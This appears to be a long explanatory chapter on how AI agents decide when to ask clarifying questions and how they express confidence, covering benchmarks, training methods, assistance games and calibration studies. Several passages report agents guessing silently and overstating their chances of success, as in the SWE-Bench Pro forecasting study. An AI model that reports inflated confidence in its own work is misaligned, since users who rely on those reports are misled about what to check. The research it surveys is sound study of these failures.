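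A success rate alone may not show that an agent guessed. In *EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026), agents shop or find videos on simulated websites for someone wearing smart glasses, and see what the wearer sees. In 28 of the tasks, a request like "find one like this" could refer to more than one thing in view. Asking one question would settle which, because the test gives a fixed, helpful reply to the first question, whatever its wording.

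Four of the models succeeded in 78 of 112 runs on these tasks (70%). For each successful run, Chen and colleagues checked what the agent knew when it made its choice. In 69 of them, the agent still had at least two possible readings that called for different choices. It had received an answer to a question in only three runs. In another three, it had seen enough to choose correctly, and the last three were unclear.

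The models guessed the right meaning 70% of the time. When the same models received the request with the meaning spelled out, they succeeded in 111 of 112 runs, so most of the 34 failures were probably avoidable. A user who looked only at the successes would think the agent had understood, even though it had guessed. Still, someone who wanted a video about ironing might prefer a quick guess to a question.

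EgoUseBench also shows how an agent can act on new information and still get the task wrong. In one run, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had saved a lesson on ironing a T-shirt when the user asked for a tutorial on operating the iron instead. It found a suitable one and saved it, but left the first lesson in the list. On 98 tasks where the user changed the request, the model succeeded 73.5% of the time if the change came while it was working and 53.1% if it came after it had finished. It solved 26 of the tasks only when the change came early. When the change came late, it found everything the user now wanted in 20 of those 26 but left something extra in place.

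### Questions that miss what the user left out

Agents can also ask about the wrong points. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) had simulated users with different backgrounds restate 74 web tasks in their own words. These users left out some requirements, described others loosely and added a few of their own. Across nine models, average task completion fell from 69% with the original instructions to 44% with the users' versions.

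The agents asked 609 questions in the main experiment, and only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out. Some of the others may have been sensible checks.

When Li and colleagues required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting, its completion rate on the reworded requests didn't improve, going from 43% to 42%. Part of the reason is that agents mostly failed at things the user had already asked for. Of the 1,230 cases in which an agent did worse with a reworded request, 60% were cases where it worked on what the user had asked for and got it wrong. Only 17% lost points solely on requirements the user had never mentioned. In another 11%, the user had asked the agent to stop early, for instance to review a draft, and the scoring counted stopping as a failure.

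### Facts that change the plan

Some missing facts don't affect what an agent should do. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Ask2Decide, which tests whether agents can tell which missing facts matter. It has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles or assigning nurses. The agent gets a request and the organisation's records, while an operator (a person or a simulated user) knows several facts about the current day that aren't in the records.

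In one task, two vehicles take passengers from door to door. The operator knows that vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00 and vehicle 2 by 10:40. Only the first deadline affects the best plan. Tang, Fan and colleagues call the second a twin because it has the same form and sounds just as important. The operator answers only questions about something specific, such as "When does vehicle 1 have to be back?", and reveals nothing when asked "Any other constraints?"

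An optimisation program works out how much each fact matters. It considers the problem with the fact and without it, and looks for the single plan that does least badly across the two:

regret = the smallest possible value of max(loss without the fact, loss with the fact)

The loss is 0 for the best possible plan and 1 for a plan that nobody could carry out. If the regret is 0, the same plan is best either way, so there is no reason to ask. Unlike the rule for Ruth's report, this calculation doesn't require estimating how likely the fact is.

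An agent may not need to ask about a fact even when it has a large effect on profit. In a task about blending sweets, the best possible profit today is $2,800, but it would appear to be $3,250 if the agent used the old price of glucose syrup in the records. The best blend is the same at either price, so asking about glucose gains nothing once the agent knows the other facts. The price of maltose changes the best blend, so the agent should ask about that.

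The table shows how four models did with a simulated operator. The last two columns give the share of facts each model had learned before submitting its first plan.

| Model | Questions per task | First plan unworkable | Facts learned that change the plan | Twins learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 43% | 38% |
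| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 3% | 0% |

The same models produced unworkable first plans on only 5–28% of tasks when they had every fact from the start, so most of the trouble came from facts they hadn't found out. The three models that asked regularly were only slightly more likely to learn a fact that mattered than a fact that didn't. Even this small difference disappeared on 17 of the larger tasks, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task and learned 37% of the facts that mattered and 39% of their twins, the paired facts that didn't matter.

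An agent could choose better questions by trying out possible answers before it asks. For Ruth's report, it can calculate every region's sales with and without returns. If the sales trend reverses only in Leeds, it knows what to ask about and why. If the differences wouldn't matter to the board, it can choose one method and mention it in a footnote. Tang, Fan and colleagues suggest a similar approach for planning, in which the optimisation program ranks the questions, but they haven't yet tested it.

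### How people answer

Even the right question may get a poor reply. In Ask2Decide, 19 people played the operator in 79 sessions covering 22 of the tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent. Their replies were short and usually contained one or two facts. People differed most from a simulated user when the agent proposed a wrong plan. In 43% of their replies to such plans, they rejected the plan or hinted at a problem without stating the fact that would correct it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user.

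A bare "no" is quick to type, and the person may expect the agent to ask what is wrong. Developers do much the same when they tell a coding assistant "Nope, still gray." The 43% figure may not hold elsewhere because the participants weren't experts in the work, had the facts on a list in front of them, and were told to answer only specific questions.

Tang, Fan and colleagues used these sessions to build a second simulated user that imitates how people reply. The table compares all three on the same 22 tasks.

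| | People | Ordinary simulated user | Simulated user modelled on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average characters per reply | 24 | 35 | 25 |
| Facts given per reply | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Replies to a wrong plan that omit the correcting fact | 43% | 7% | 48% |
| Final plans that could be carried out | 91.5% | 93.9% | 92.4% |

The final plans were about equally good, partly because the agent could revise a rejected plan twice. The first plans differed more, and were unworkable in 33% of sessions with people and 49% with the ordinary simulated user. Testing an agent with a simulated user instead of people therefore doesn't always make it look better.

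Other simulated users have different faults. Li and colleagues cite a study in which 451 people took the place of the simulated customers in a well-known test of customer-service agents. The simulated customers were wordier and more polite than the people, and gave more complete information at the start. In PersonaCUABench, some simulated users invented requirements. Forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask a question when it already had the full original instructions for tasks such as ordering food reduced completion from 58% to 47%, because the answers added conditions that weren't in the instructions.

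Scores from such tests are better for comparing agents, or the same agent under two conditions, than for predicting how often an agent will succeed with Ruth. In Ask2Decide, for example, having all the facts at the start helped a lot with either simulated user. But the 80% on HiL-Bench depends on a simulated colleague who always replies at once with the exact value. Ruth might be in a meeting, remember the wrong figure, or answer only half the question. She might also be more helpful, since she could respond to a clumsy question by explaining what the agent should have asked.

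Tests that let an agent revise its work can also make poor questioning look better than it is. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost nothing in Ask2Decide, and 98% of its first plans were unworkable, compared with 58% after up to two rejections. The rejections showed that something was wrong, which the model hadn't checked for itself. That is acceptable while the plan is only a draft, but it comes too late if the agent has already sent the drivers out.

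When Ruth rejects an agent's work without saying why, the agent should ask another specific question. If she replies "Leeds is wrong", the cause could be returns, the date range or a missing customer, and an agent that changes all three may break two things that were right. It could instead ask, "Is it the returns? I left them in." Ruth can make that question unnecessary by replying "Leeds should be after returns", and adding "same for every region" if that is what she means.

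## Why models guess, and how they are trained to ask

An agent that doesn't ask Ruth about returns may be doing what its training rewarded. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then adjust it by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. People, or models that imitate people's choices, produce many of the scores by comparing two replies to the same message. Where a computer can check the work, as with software, automatic tests score the final result.

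### What a guess earns

Suppose there is again an 80% chance that Ruth wants returns subtracted, and a good report earns 1 point. The table shows what the agent would earn under three ways of scoring.

| What the agent does | Rater sees the first reply only | Test of the result, nobody to ask | Test of the result, someone to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Guesses wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 |
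| Guesses (average) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Asks first | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the first column, the rater doesn't know what Ruth wanted, so either report looks complete and a question looks like no work at all. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example, in which a user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. One reply was a full program that also removed common words, which the user hadn't requested. Another asked about such details first. A language model scoring the replies for helpfulness rated the full program higher, even though the program was wrong.

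In the second column, a question scores zero because nobody answers it. Asking outscores guessing only in the third column, by an average of 0.2 points. If the agent could guess right 95% of the time, that advantage would shrink to 0.05.

Even that advantage may never affect the model's training. In a common form of *reinforcement learning*, which is training by trial and reward, the model attempts each task several times, and the training favours attempts that score above the group's average. If the model guesses in all five attempts, and each guess has an 80% chance of being right, there is a 33% chance that all five are right. They then earn the same reward, and the model learns nothing from them. If only some are right, the training favours the right guesses over the wrong ones, but it can't favour asking until the model happens to try it.

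### Fewer questions than people ask

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) gave an early measurement of the result. It used 300 conversations from emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity, in which one person had the expert's role. At each of the expert's turns, GPT-3.5 was given the conversation so far and wrote the next message. Its messages were on average 77.5% less likely than the human experts' to contain a grounding act, meaning a request for clarification, a follow-up question or a plain acknowledgement. English teachers asked for clarification in 3.8% of their turns, and the model did so in 0.6%. In the emotional support and charity conversations, the model never asked for clarification.

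Shaikh and colleagues said training on raters' preferences was to blame, but their evidence is mixed. They compared versions of the model Mistral with and without this training in the emotional-support conversations. The preference-trained version asked fewer follow-up questions (16% of turns against 20%) but gave more acknowledgements (19% against 12%), and both asked for clarification in under 1% of turns.

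GPT-3.5 is obsolete, but later studies found a similar gap. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) found that in real chat logs, people were three times as likely as models to clarify something and sixteen times as likely to make a follow-up request. Some of that difference is natural, because the users were the ones who knew what they wanted. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) tested ten models and found that they tended to answer too early and did worse as conversations grew longer.

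*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) suggests that models trained to reason before replying ask more questions than earlier ones. However, Llama 3.3 70B, by far the largest model tested, asked the most questions even though it isn't a specialised reasoning model, so size may matter too. By late 2026, the best agents were finding most of the gaps in HiL-Bench's tasks. The ranking doesn't show how their developers achieved this, but researchers have published several methods for smaller models.

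### Rewarding the conversation a reply leads to

CollabLLM scores a reply by the conversation that follows it. After the model replies, a simulated user with a hidden goal continues the conversation for a couple of turns. The reward combines how well the result meets the goal, how much text the user had to read and write, and how engaging the conversation is, as rated by another language model. Training then favours replies that lead to high-scoring conversations. In the word-splitting example, the question scored far above the finished program once the reward included the next two turns.

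Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion *parameters* (the numbers that training adjusts). They compared it with the original model and with the original model instructed to ask questions. The table shows the most interactive of their four trained versions.

| Task with a simulated user | Unchanged | Told to ask | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents (similarity to the target text, out of 100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
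| Code that passed its tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Maths problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

Wu and colleagues describe this as an 18.5% improvement in task performance, which is relative to the better of the two baselines. The absolute gains over that baseline are 2 to 4 points.

They also had 201 people write documents with one of the three versions. Compared with people using the unchanged model, those using the trained one took 10.4% less time and were more likely to rate their document very good (57% versus 39%). People took longest with the version instructed to ask questions, and one participant complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". The ratings may make the trained model look better than it is, since participants judged their own documents. *Is That Clear?* (2026) warns that answering an assistant's questions may make people feel understood and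 so less inclined to check its work, even when it contains errors.

After training on code alone, the model also asked for clarification more often when answering questions about short passages, though not very selectively. It asked on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. If 22% of the questions are ambiguous, as in the data set's training portion, the trained model makes about 80 more useful requests for clarification per thousand questions, and about 140 more needless ones.

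### Rewarding what the answer adds

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, reward each question by what its answer contributes. Their method, CIGAsk, keeps a frozen copy of the model as it was before this training. The copy calculates the probability of the right result twice, once with the user's answer in view and once without it:

reward for the question = 0.3 × log(probability with the answer / probability without it)

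In one example, a user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward", and the table covers both 2018 and 2019. Suppose the copy gives the right figure a 20% probability. If the agent asks "Which period are you asking about?" and the answer raises this to 80%, the question scores 0.3 × log 4, or about 0.42. If it instead asks "Could you provide more context?", the reply only restates the request, so the probability hardly changes and the question scores almost nothing.

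This reward can't help if the model never asks, so CIGAsk adds a second reward for timing. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, and loses 0.3 for not asking about an ambiguous request or for asking about a clear one.

The main test uses questions about financial tables, with GPT-4o playing the user. The answer score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the answer's wording matches that of the correct answer. All five versions start from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

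| What the model learned from | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 0.58 | 0% | 0% |
| Examples, then scores for the final answer | 0.68 | 9% | 4% |
| The same, plus the reward for useful answers | 0.74 | 17% | 4% |
| The same, plus the reward for timing instead | 0.74 | 76% | 17% |
| Both extra rewards | 0.80 | 87% | 26% |

The second row supports the earlier arithmetic. The model had someone to ask and was rewarded for a correct answer whether or not it asked, yet it asked about only one in eleven ambiguous requests.

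At the rates in the last row, roughly 60% of the trained model's questions concern requests that were already clear, because only about 16% of the requests in this data set are ambiguous. The answer score doesn't reflect these unnecessary questions. The method doesn't always have this problem, since a version based on Google's Gemma 2 asked about 81% of ambiguous requests and only 3% of clear ones. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

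Li, Wu and Meng say that CIGAsk transfers across data sets, but for two of the three they retrained the model on the new data. Those results show that the training method works on other data, not that a trained model's skill carries over. They also tested a trained model on two sets of general-knowledge questions without retraining it. It answered about as well as before and asked about 6% and 9% of the questions, so it had at least not learned to ask every time.

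The method also depends on sensible answers from the simulated user during training. When a weaker model played the user, its replies fitted the intended meaning in only one of the eight cases the researchers checked by hand. A model trained with that user asked for clarification on 46% of ambiguous requests instead of 87%.

### Comparing asking with carrying on

An answer can be informative without changing what the agent should do, as with the twin facts in Ask2Decide. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains an agent on how much a question improves the final result.

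To find out what a question is worth, CLEAT returns to the same point in the same task, with the same hidden goal, and tries both courses several times:

value of the question = average result after asking − average result after carrying on

If Ruth's agent gets the report right in eight runs out of ten without asking, and in nine out of ten when it asks about returns first, the question is worth 0.1. The question is worth nothing if the agent ignores the answer, or would have found it anyway by checking last quarter's report. The classical value of information assumes the decision-maker makes the best use of what it learns. CLEAT measures what this agent gains, which can be less.

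These comparisons train the agent together with a small predictor that estimates the value of each possible question. The agent's abilities change during training, which changes how much each question helps it, so the predictor keeps learning from new runs. After training, the user is asked the question with the highest estimated value, if the predictor estimates any gain from asking it.

On simulated travel planning, the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3 succeeded 27% of the time before training and 64% after CLEAT. The best alternative, training on worked examples, reached 50%. With the predictor switched off, the agent still succeeded 59% of the time, so most of the improvement was in the agent itself.

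CLEAT had the highest average in all ten of its test settings, but five of those leads were smaller than the typical variation between its own training runs. Two settings were games it hadn't trained on. Success in one rose from 49% to 58%, compared with 55% for the best alternative, and the score in the other rose from 186 to 209, compared with 200. This is only modest evidence that the skill carries over, because the games belong to the same collection as some of the training tasks. The method is also hard to apply outside a simulation, because a real user can't repeat the same moment ten times.

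### Rewarding questions that hit a gap

When developers know the gaps in a brief in advance, they can reward the agent for finding them. Scale Labs trained Qwen3 32B this way on tasks from HiL-Bench. It based the reward on Ask-F1, which combines the accuracy of an agent's questions with the share of gaps they cover, but split it into parts so that the model would get a signal after every question. The model received 0.3 for a question that addressed a new gap and lost 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it also received a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found.

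An agent that found four gaps out of five with six questions would earn 1.2 − 0.2 + 0.8, or 1.8 points. If it needed fifty questions to find the same four, it would score −2.6. The reward still encourages speculative questions. In a task with five gaps, a hit adds 0.5 points in total and a miss subtracts 0.1, so a question raises the expected score if it has a better than one-in-six chance of finding a gap, a threshold Ruth might well set higher.

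Scale Labs trained the model on 120 tasks from one field, either database queries or software changes, and tested it on 30 new tasks from each. After training, the model asked more accurate questions, found more of the gaps and completed more tasks. Training in either field also improved its questions in the other, though by less than training in the same field. The paper's text doesn't include the size of these gains, and 30 tasks per field is a small test. The same simulated colleague answered the questions in both fields, so the improvement across fields doesn't show that the model would cope with a different kind of person.

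### Leaving the model as it is

None of these methods is available to someone who rents a model from a large company and can't retrain it. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) leave the model unchanged and split its job between two agents. One does the programming, and the other watches the work for missing information. The idea is that an agent busy with code is less likely to notice what the brief left out.

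In a study using Claude Sonnet 4.5 on software repairs with details removed from the brief, a pair of agents solved 69.4% of the tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that could also ask questions. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an article on the study, reports that the model solved 54.8% when it couldn't ask and 70.4% with the full brief. The single agent therefore made up about 40% of the difference between those two rates, and the pair made up more than 90%.

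The pair asked questions on 69% of the tasks, about three each time. On the rest, it did about as well as an agent that couldn't ask, so it seems to have lost little by not asking. With another model, Kimi K2.6, the pair also reached a 69.4% success rate, but it asked almost nine questions on each task where it asked any. A separate detector can thus raise the success rate without keeping the number of questions low.

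*CONTRA* (2026) compared several ways of asking on a different set of programming tasks, with a limit of five questions, and found that the approach of *Ask or Assume?* often missed necessary questions. CONTRA's own method first looks for as many possible questions as it can, then discards those whose answers wouldn't change the program. It had the best combined score for accuracy and coverage with all four models tested, including GPT-5.5.

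No study has compared a separate detector with all four kinds of training on the same model and tasks, so the gains above can't be used to rank the methods. A detector is the practical choice for a rented model, and developers can add one today, although it uses extra computing on every task. Training builds the habit of asking into the model, but the published results come from models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, most of which started from a low level, so a stronger model that already asks well may gain less.

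### When the agent is never told the goal

All these methods add a reward for asking to an agent that otherwise works towards a fixed target. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, changes the target with a model called the *assistance game*. A person and an agent act in the same situation and receive the same reward, which depends on the person's goal. The person knows the goal, but the agent has only a probability for each possible goal and must infer the actual one from what the person says and does.

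Suppose Ruth asks for "a write-up of the Leeds results". The agent estimates a 60% chance that she wants a paper for the board and a 40% chance that she wants a notice for the Leeds staff. The right document is worth 10 to her and the wrong one 0, and answering a question subtracts 1.

| What the agent does | She wants the board paper (60%) | She wants the staff notice (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
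| Writes the board paper | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Writes the staff notice | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Asks, then writes the right one | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Asking is better by 3, which matches the earlier rule for when to ask: a 40% chance of losing 10, minus the penalty of 1 for asking. With these values, the agent gains from asking whenever the more likely goal has a probability below 90%. It gains even without an added bonus for questions, because asking lets it pick the best document for each case instead of one document for both.

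An agent with a fixed goal has no such reason to ask. If its developers had told it the task was to produce a board paper, it would have no doubt about what to write, and asking would only lose it a point. It would write the board paper even if Ruth wanted the notice.

The agent can also learn what Ruth wants without asking. Suppose Ruth opens the board's template, which she would do 90% of the time if she wanted the board paper and 20% of the time if she wanted the notice. The probability that she wants the board paper rises to 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.08), or 87%, and asking is now better by only 0.3. After one more hint, the agent should get on with the work. Ruth also has a reason to give hints, because she shares the reward.

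The example works because it has only two goals and the right one is among them. If Ruth wanted a summary for an insurer, an agent that considered only the board and the staff could become very confident in the wrong answer. The agent also needs an accurate picture of how people behave, or it will mistake a slip for a preference. The basic game also assumes that Ruth knows what she wants, but she may not have decided.

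Assistance games also take a lot of calculation to solve. A report with twenty independent yes-or-no choices has more than a million possible versions, and the agent has to plan for what Ruth might do next under each. For years, researchers could solve only very small games.

Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues went much further in *AssistanceZero* (2025). Their assistant helps a person build a house in the video game Minecraft without seeing the design, which could be any of more than 10^400 possibilities. A neural network predicts what the person will do next and what they would value, and the assistant uses these predictions to search ahead, much as chess and Go programs do, instead of listing every design. In a test with people, the assistant reduced the number of actions they needed to finish a building. But placing blocks is much easier to simulate than office work, and each block the person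 places gives clear evidence of the design.

CLEAT's training has part of the same structure, since the agent is rewarded for meeting a user's goal that it never sees. But the simulated user doesn't learn or adapt to help the agent, as a partner in the full game would. Somebody also has to write down each hidden goal so that a program can score the result, and it is still hard to state in advance what a person wants.

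## Saying how sure one is

If Ruth asks Daniel whether the Leeds figures include returns, "Yes" and "Um, I think so" give her the same answer, but after the second she will probably check before she tells the board. People constantly signal how sure they are, often without meaning to. An agent's typed message has no pauses or tone of voice, so the agent needs another way to show Ruth how far to rely on what it says.

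### What a pause tells the listener

In 1993, Smith and Clark asked people general-knowledge questions, then had them rate their *feeling of knowing*, which is how sure they were that they would recognise each answer in a multiple-choice test. According to *How Children and Adults Produce and Perceive Uncertainty in Audiovisual Speech* (Krahmer and Swerts, 2005), people who were unsure of an answer took longer to give it, said "um" or "uh", let their pitch rise, or added "I guess" or "I think". One suggested reason is that a wrong answer is less embarrassing if the speaker sounded doubtful.

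Listeners pick up these signals. In *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, Brennan and Williams (1995) asked people to judge from recorded replies what the speakers knew. A long pause before an answer, or a rising tone in it, made listeners think the speaker was less likely to know. A long pause before "I don't know" had the opposite effect, presumably because it suggested the speaker almost had the answer. Listeners' judgements shifted in the same way when Brennan and Williams edited the recordings to change only the length of the pause, to either one second or five. A pause filled with "um" or "uh" had a stronger effect than a silent one.

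This works only if speakers hesitate when they are in doubt. Krahmer and Swerts filmed 20 adults and 21 children aged seven and eight, and found that the children showed their uncertainty less clearly. Both adults and children were worse at judging how sure a speaker was when the speaker was a child.

A language model's "I think" could mislead Ruth in a similar way. The model learned the phrase from human writing, where it may express doubt, politeness or habit. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that such phrases don't reliably reflect a model's internal confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer.

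### Scoring ten stated confidences

*Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches how often one is right. If an agent is well calibrated, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct.

Suppose an agent sends Ruth ten regional totals and says how confident it is in each. It is 90% confident in five of them, and all five (100%) are right. It is 50% confident in the other five, and two (40%) are right. Accuracy in each group differs from the stated confidence by 10 percentage points, so the average calibration error is 10 points.

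The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between each confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A lower score is better. A right answer at 90% adds 0.01 to the total, and any answer at 50% adds 0.25, so the agent's score is (5 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.25) / 10, or 0.13.

The table compares this agent with two others that produce the same totals but express the same confidence in all ten.

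| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for five, 50% for five | 10 points | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| 70% for all ten | 0 points | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 95% for all ten | 25 points | 0.27 | 0.50 |

*Discrimination* is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The agent that always says 70% is perfectly calibrated, but Ruth can't tell from its confidence which totals to check. The first agent has a worse calibration error and is much more useful. (Ten answers are also far too few to measure calibration. An agent that is right exactly 90% of the time would still get five out of five 59% of the time.)

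The Brier score rewards honesty. If the real chance of being right is p and the agent states c, its average score is

p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

Only the second part depends on the agent's stated confidence, c, and it is smallest when c equals the real chance, p. If the real chance is 70%, saying 70% gives an average score of 0.21, and saying 95% gives 0.27. A score based on the unsquared difference would encourage exaggeration, because saying 70% would give an average of 0.42, while saying 100% would give a better average of 0.30.

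### Doubt about the request and doubt about the work

Suppose the agent is 80% sure that Ruth wants returns subtracted and 90% sure that its formula subtracts them correctly. If the two are independent, the chance that the total is right is 72%. Asking Ruth would raise this to 90%, while testing the formula would raise it to 80%. If the agent reports only "72%", Ruth can't tell whether it needs an answer from her or a test of the formula.

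An agent should ask when it is unsure what the principal wants, because testing the formula won't reveal Ruth's preference. If it isn't sure an action will work, it should check for itself, since Ruth has never seen the formula and would be guessing. This rule has exceptions, because last quarter's report may show what she wants, and she may know that the finance system drops refunds made after the 28th.

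In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) tested whether agents ask better questions if they report doubt about the request separately from doubt about their next action. Before each action, the agent rated how incomplete the request was. A rating of 0 meant that the request specified everything, 0.5 that it left open a choice on which the user probably had a preference, and 1 that critical details were missing. At 0.5 or above, the agent had to ask for clarification. It separately reported its confidence that the action would help complete the task.

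Matsnev compared this with two simpler instructions, under which the agent gave a single confidence and either did or didn't see its earlier ratings. Five models, including GPT-5.1, tried shopping tasks and simulated household chores, and about half of the requests had a detail removed. The averages across the five models were:

| | One confidence | One confidence, earlier ratings visible | Two separate ratings |
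|---|---|---|---|
| Right about whether to ask, shopping | 32% | 29% | 49% |
| Right about whether to ask, chores | 58% | 63% | 68% |
| F1 for asking, shopping | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| F1 for asking, chores | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Tasks completed, all five tests | 28.6% | 27.8% | 27.0% |

F1 combines precision and recall, as in HiL-Bench, but here it scores one decision per task. The separate ratings clearly helped. But an agent that always asked would be right about half the time and have an F1 of about 0.67. Compared with that, the results are poor for shopping and only moderately good for chores. Matsnev attributes the fall in completed tasks to the extra reasoning the ratings require, but the fall is small enough that it could be due to chance.

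The agents were overconfident in their own actions in every setting. For GPT-5.1, the calibration error ranged from 24 to 66 points. Matsnev also found that a confidence score can look informative when it isn't. On the household chores, a score combining GPT-5.1's confidence at every step separated successful runs from failed ones with a discrimination of 0.90 to 0.96, but replacing the confidences with random numbers gave 0.92 to 0.94. Failed runs were longer, and the combined score tended to fall as a run got longer, regardless of the confidence the agent reported.

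### Questions that reduce doubt about the goal

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to deal only with doubt about the request. It watches another agent handle customer-service tasks, and after each tool call it either asks the user a question or stays out of the way. Its reward is

average log-probability of the user's true goal, after the answer − the same average, before the question

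The average covers the words and word fragments in a written statement of the goal. Partway through training, the average reward was about 0.15, so a typical exchange made each fragment about 16% more probable. The reward resembles the CIGAsk reward described earlier, but it measures progress towards the goal rather than towards the final answer. Staying silent earns 0, and a question that only distracts can earn a negative reward. As in Ask2Decide, the simulated user gave information only in reply to specific questions.

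Deng and colleagues trained the questioner on retail tasks and tested it alongside five agents on 115 new retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Average success rose from 23.6% without a questioner to 27.3% with the trained one, which asked 1.2 questions per task. With a larger, untrained model, which asked 2.6 questions per task, success was 23.0%. Most of the gain came from the airline tasks, where success rose by 5.4 points, or only two or three tasks per agent.

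When an agent built on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 received the user's full intent at the start, its success rate rose only from 15.4% to 18%. Most of its failures happened because it couldn't do the work, and asking the user questions would not have fixed those.

### Agents that predict their own success

An agent could also tell Ruth how likely it is to finish the job properly. She could then decide whether to delegate it, stop it halfway or review the result. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested such forecasts on 100 software tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. One copy of a model did the work, and another copy, which could read the code but not run it, estimated the chance of success at different stages.

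| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast a quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After reviewing the finished work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Discrimination before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Discrimination after reviewing it | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

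The forecasts fell during the work about as much when the agent was succeeding as when it was failing, so the drop gave little warning of failure. Claude's average forecast fell slightly further on tasks it went on to solve. Confidence jumped back up when the finished code was there to read.

Seeing the result didn't make the forecasts better at separating successes from failures, and may have made them worse. The differences are too small to be sure, though they are in the same direction for all three models. In one task, the forecaster initially gave a 45% chance of success because the work depended on an exact setting it couldn't look up. After reading a plausible-looking solution, it raised this to 82%, but the solution failed.

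Asking the reviewer to look for bugs before giving its estimate reduced the overconfidence. In another task, a reviewer approved a one-line change with 85% confidence, while a reviewer told to find problems noticed that a later step would discard the new information and gave 25%. The added instruction roughly doubled the cost of a review, from 23 to 52 cents. For GPT-5.2 Codex, however, it lowered confidence by about the same amount on good and bad work, so subtracting a fixed amount from every estimate would have had much the same effect.

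*EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models on tasks where an agent acts in a physical setting and must meet several requirements. All eight models' judgements after the work were more accurate than their forecasts beforehand. The tasks may explain the difference from the software results, since it is easier to see whether a cup is on a shelf than whether a program has a hidden fault. After the work, the models still generally overestimated how much they had completed, with calibration errors of 9 to 35 points.

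Training can improve these forecasts. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a 7-billion-parameter model attempt each household task six times and estimate at every step how likely it was to succeed in the end. The reward included a Brier score for each estimate and a small bonus for varied or moderate confidence. Calibration error fell from 42 points to under 12, and the model completed tasks as well as before. It mainly learned to recognise the tasks it tends to fail, and was much less able to distinguish good and bad attempts at the same task. Such forecasts can help Ruth decide what to delegate, but are less help in deciding whether to accept a particular report.

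### How readers take a model's word

Even if an agent estimates its own reliability well, its text may not convey that estimate to Ruth. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o with short explanations, and rated how likely each answer was to be right. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with a discrimination of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for the ratings of people reading the ordinary explanations. For the multiple-choice questions, these people mostly trusted the answers too much.

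In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and people were more confident when the wording was surer. Their confidence also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations didn't help them spot wrong answers. Ruth should be wary of being swayed by length, because an agent can write three persuasive paragraphs for a wrong total as easily as for a right one.

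Steyvers and colleagues then selected the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these, readers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Few of them knew the subjects, so when they doubted the model's answer, they had no better one to give. A warning that the model is unsure helps most if the reader can check the answer or ask somebody.

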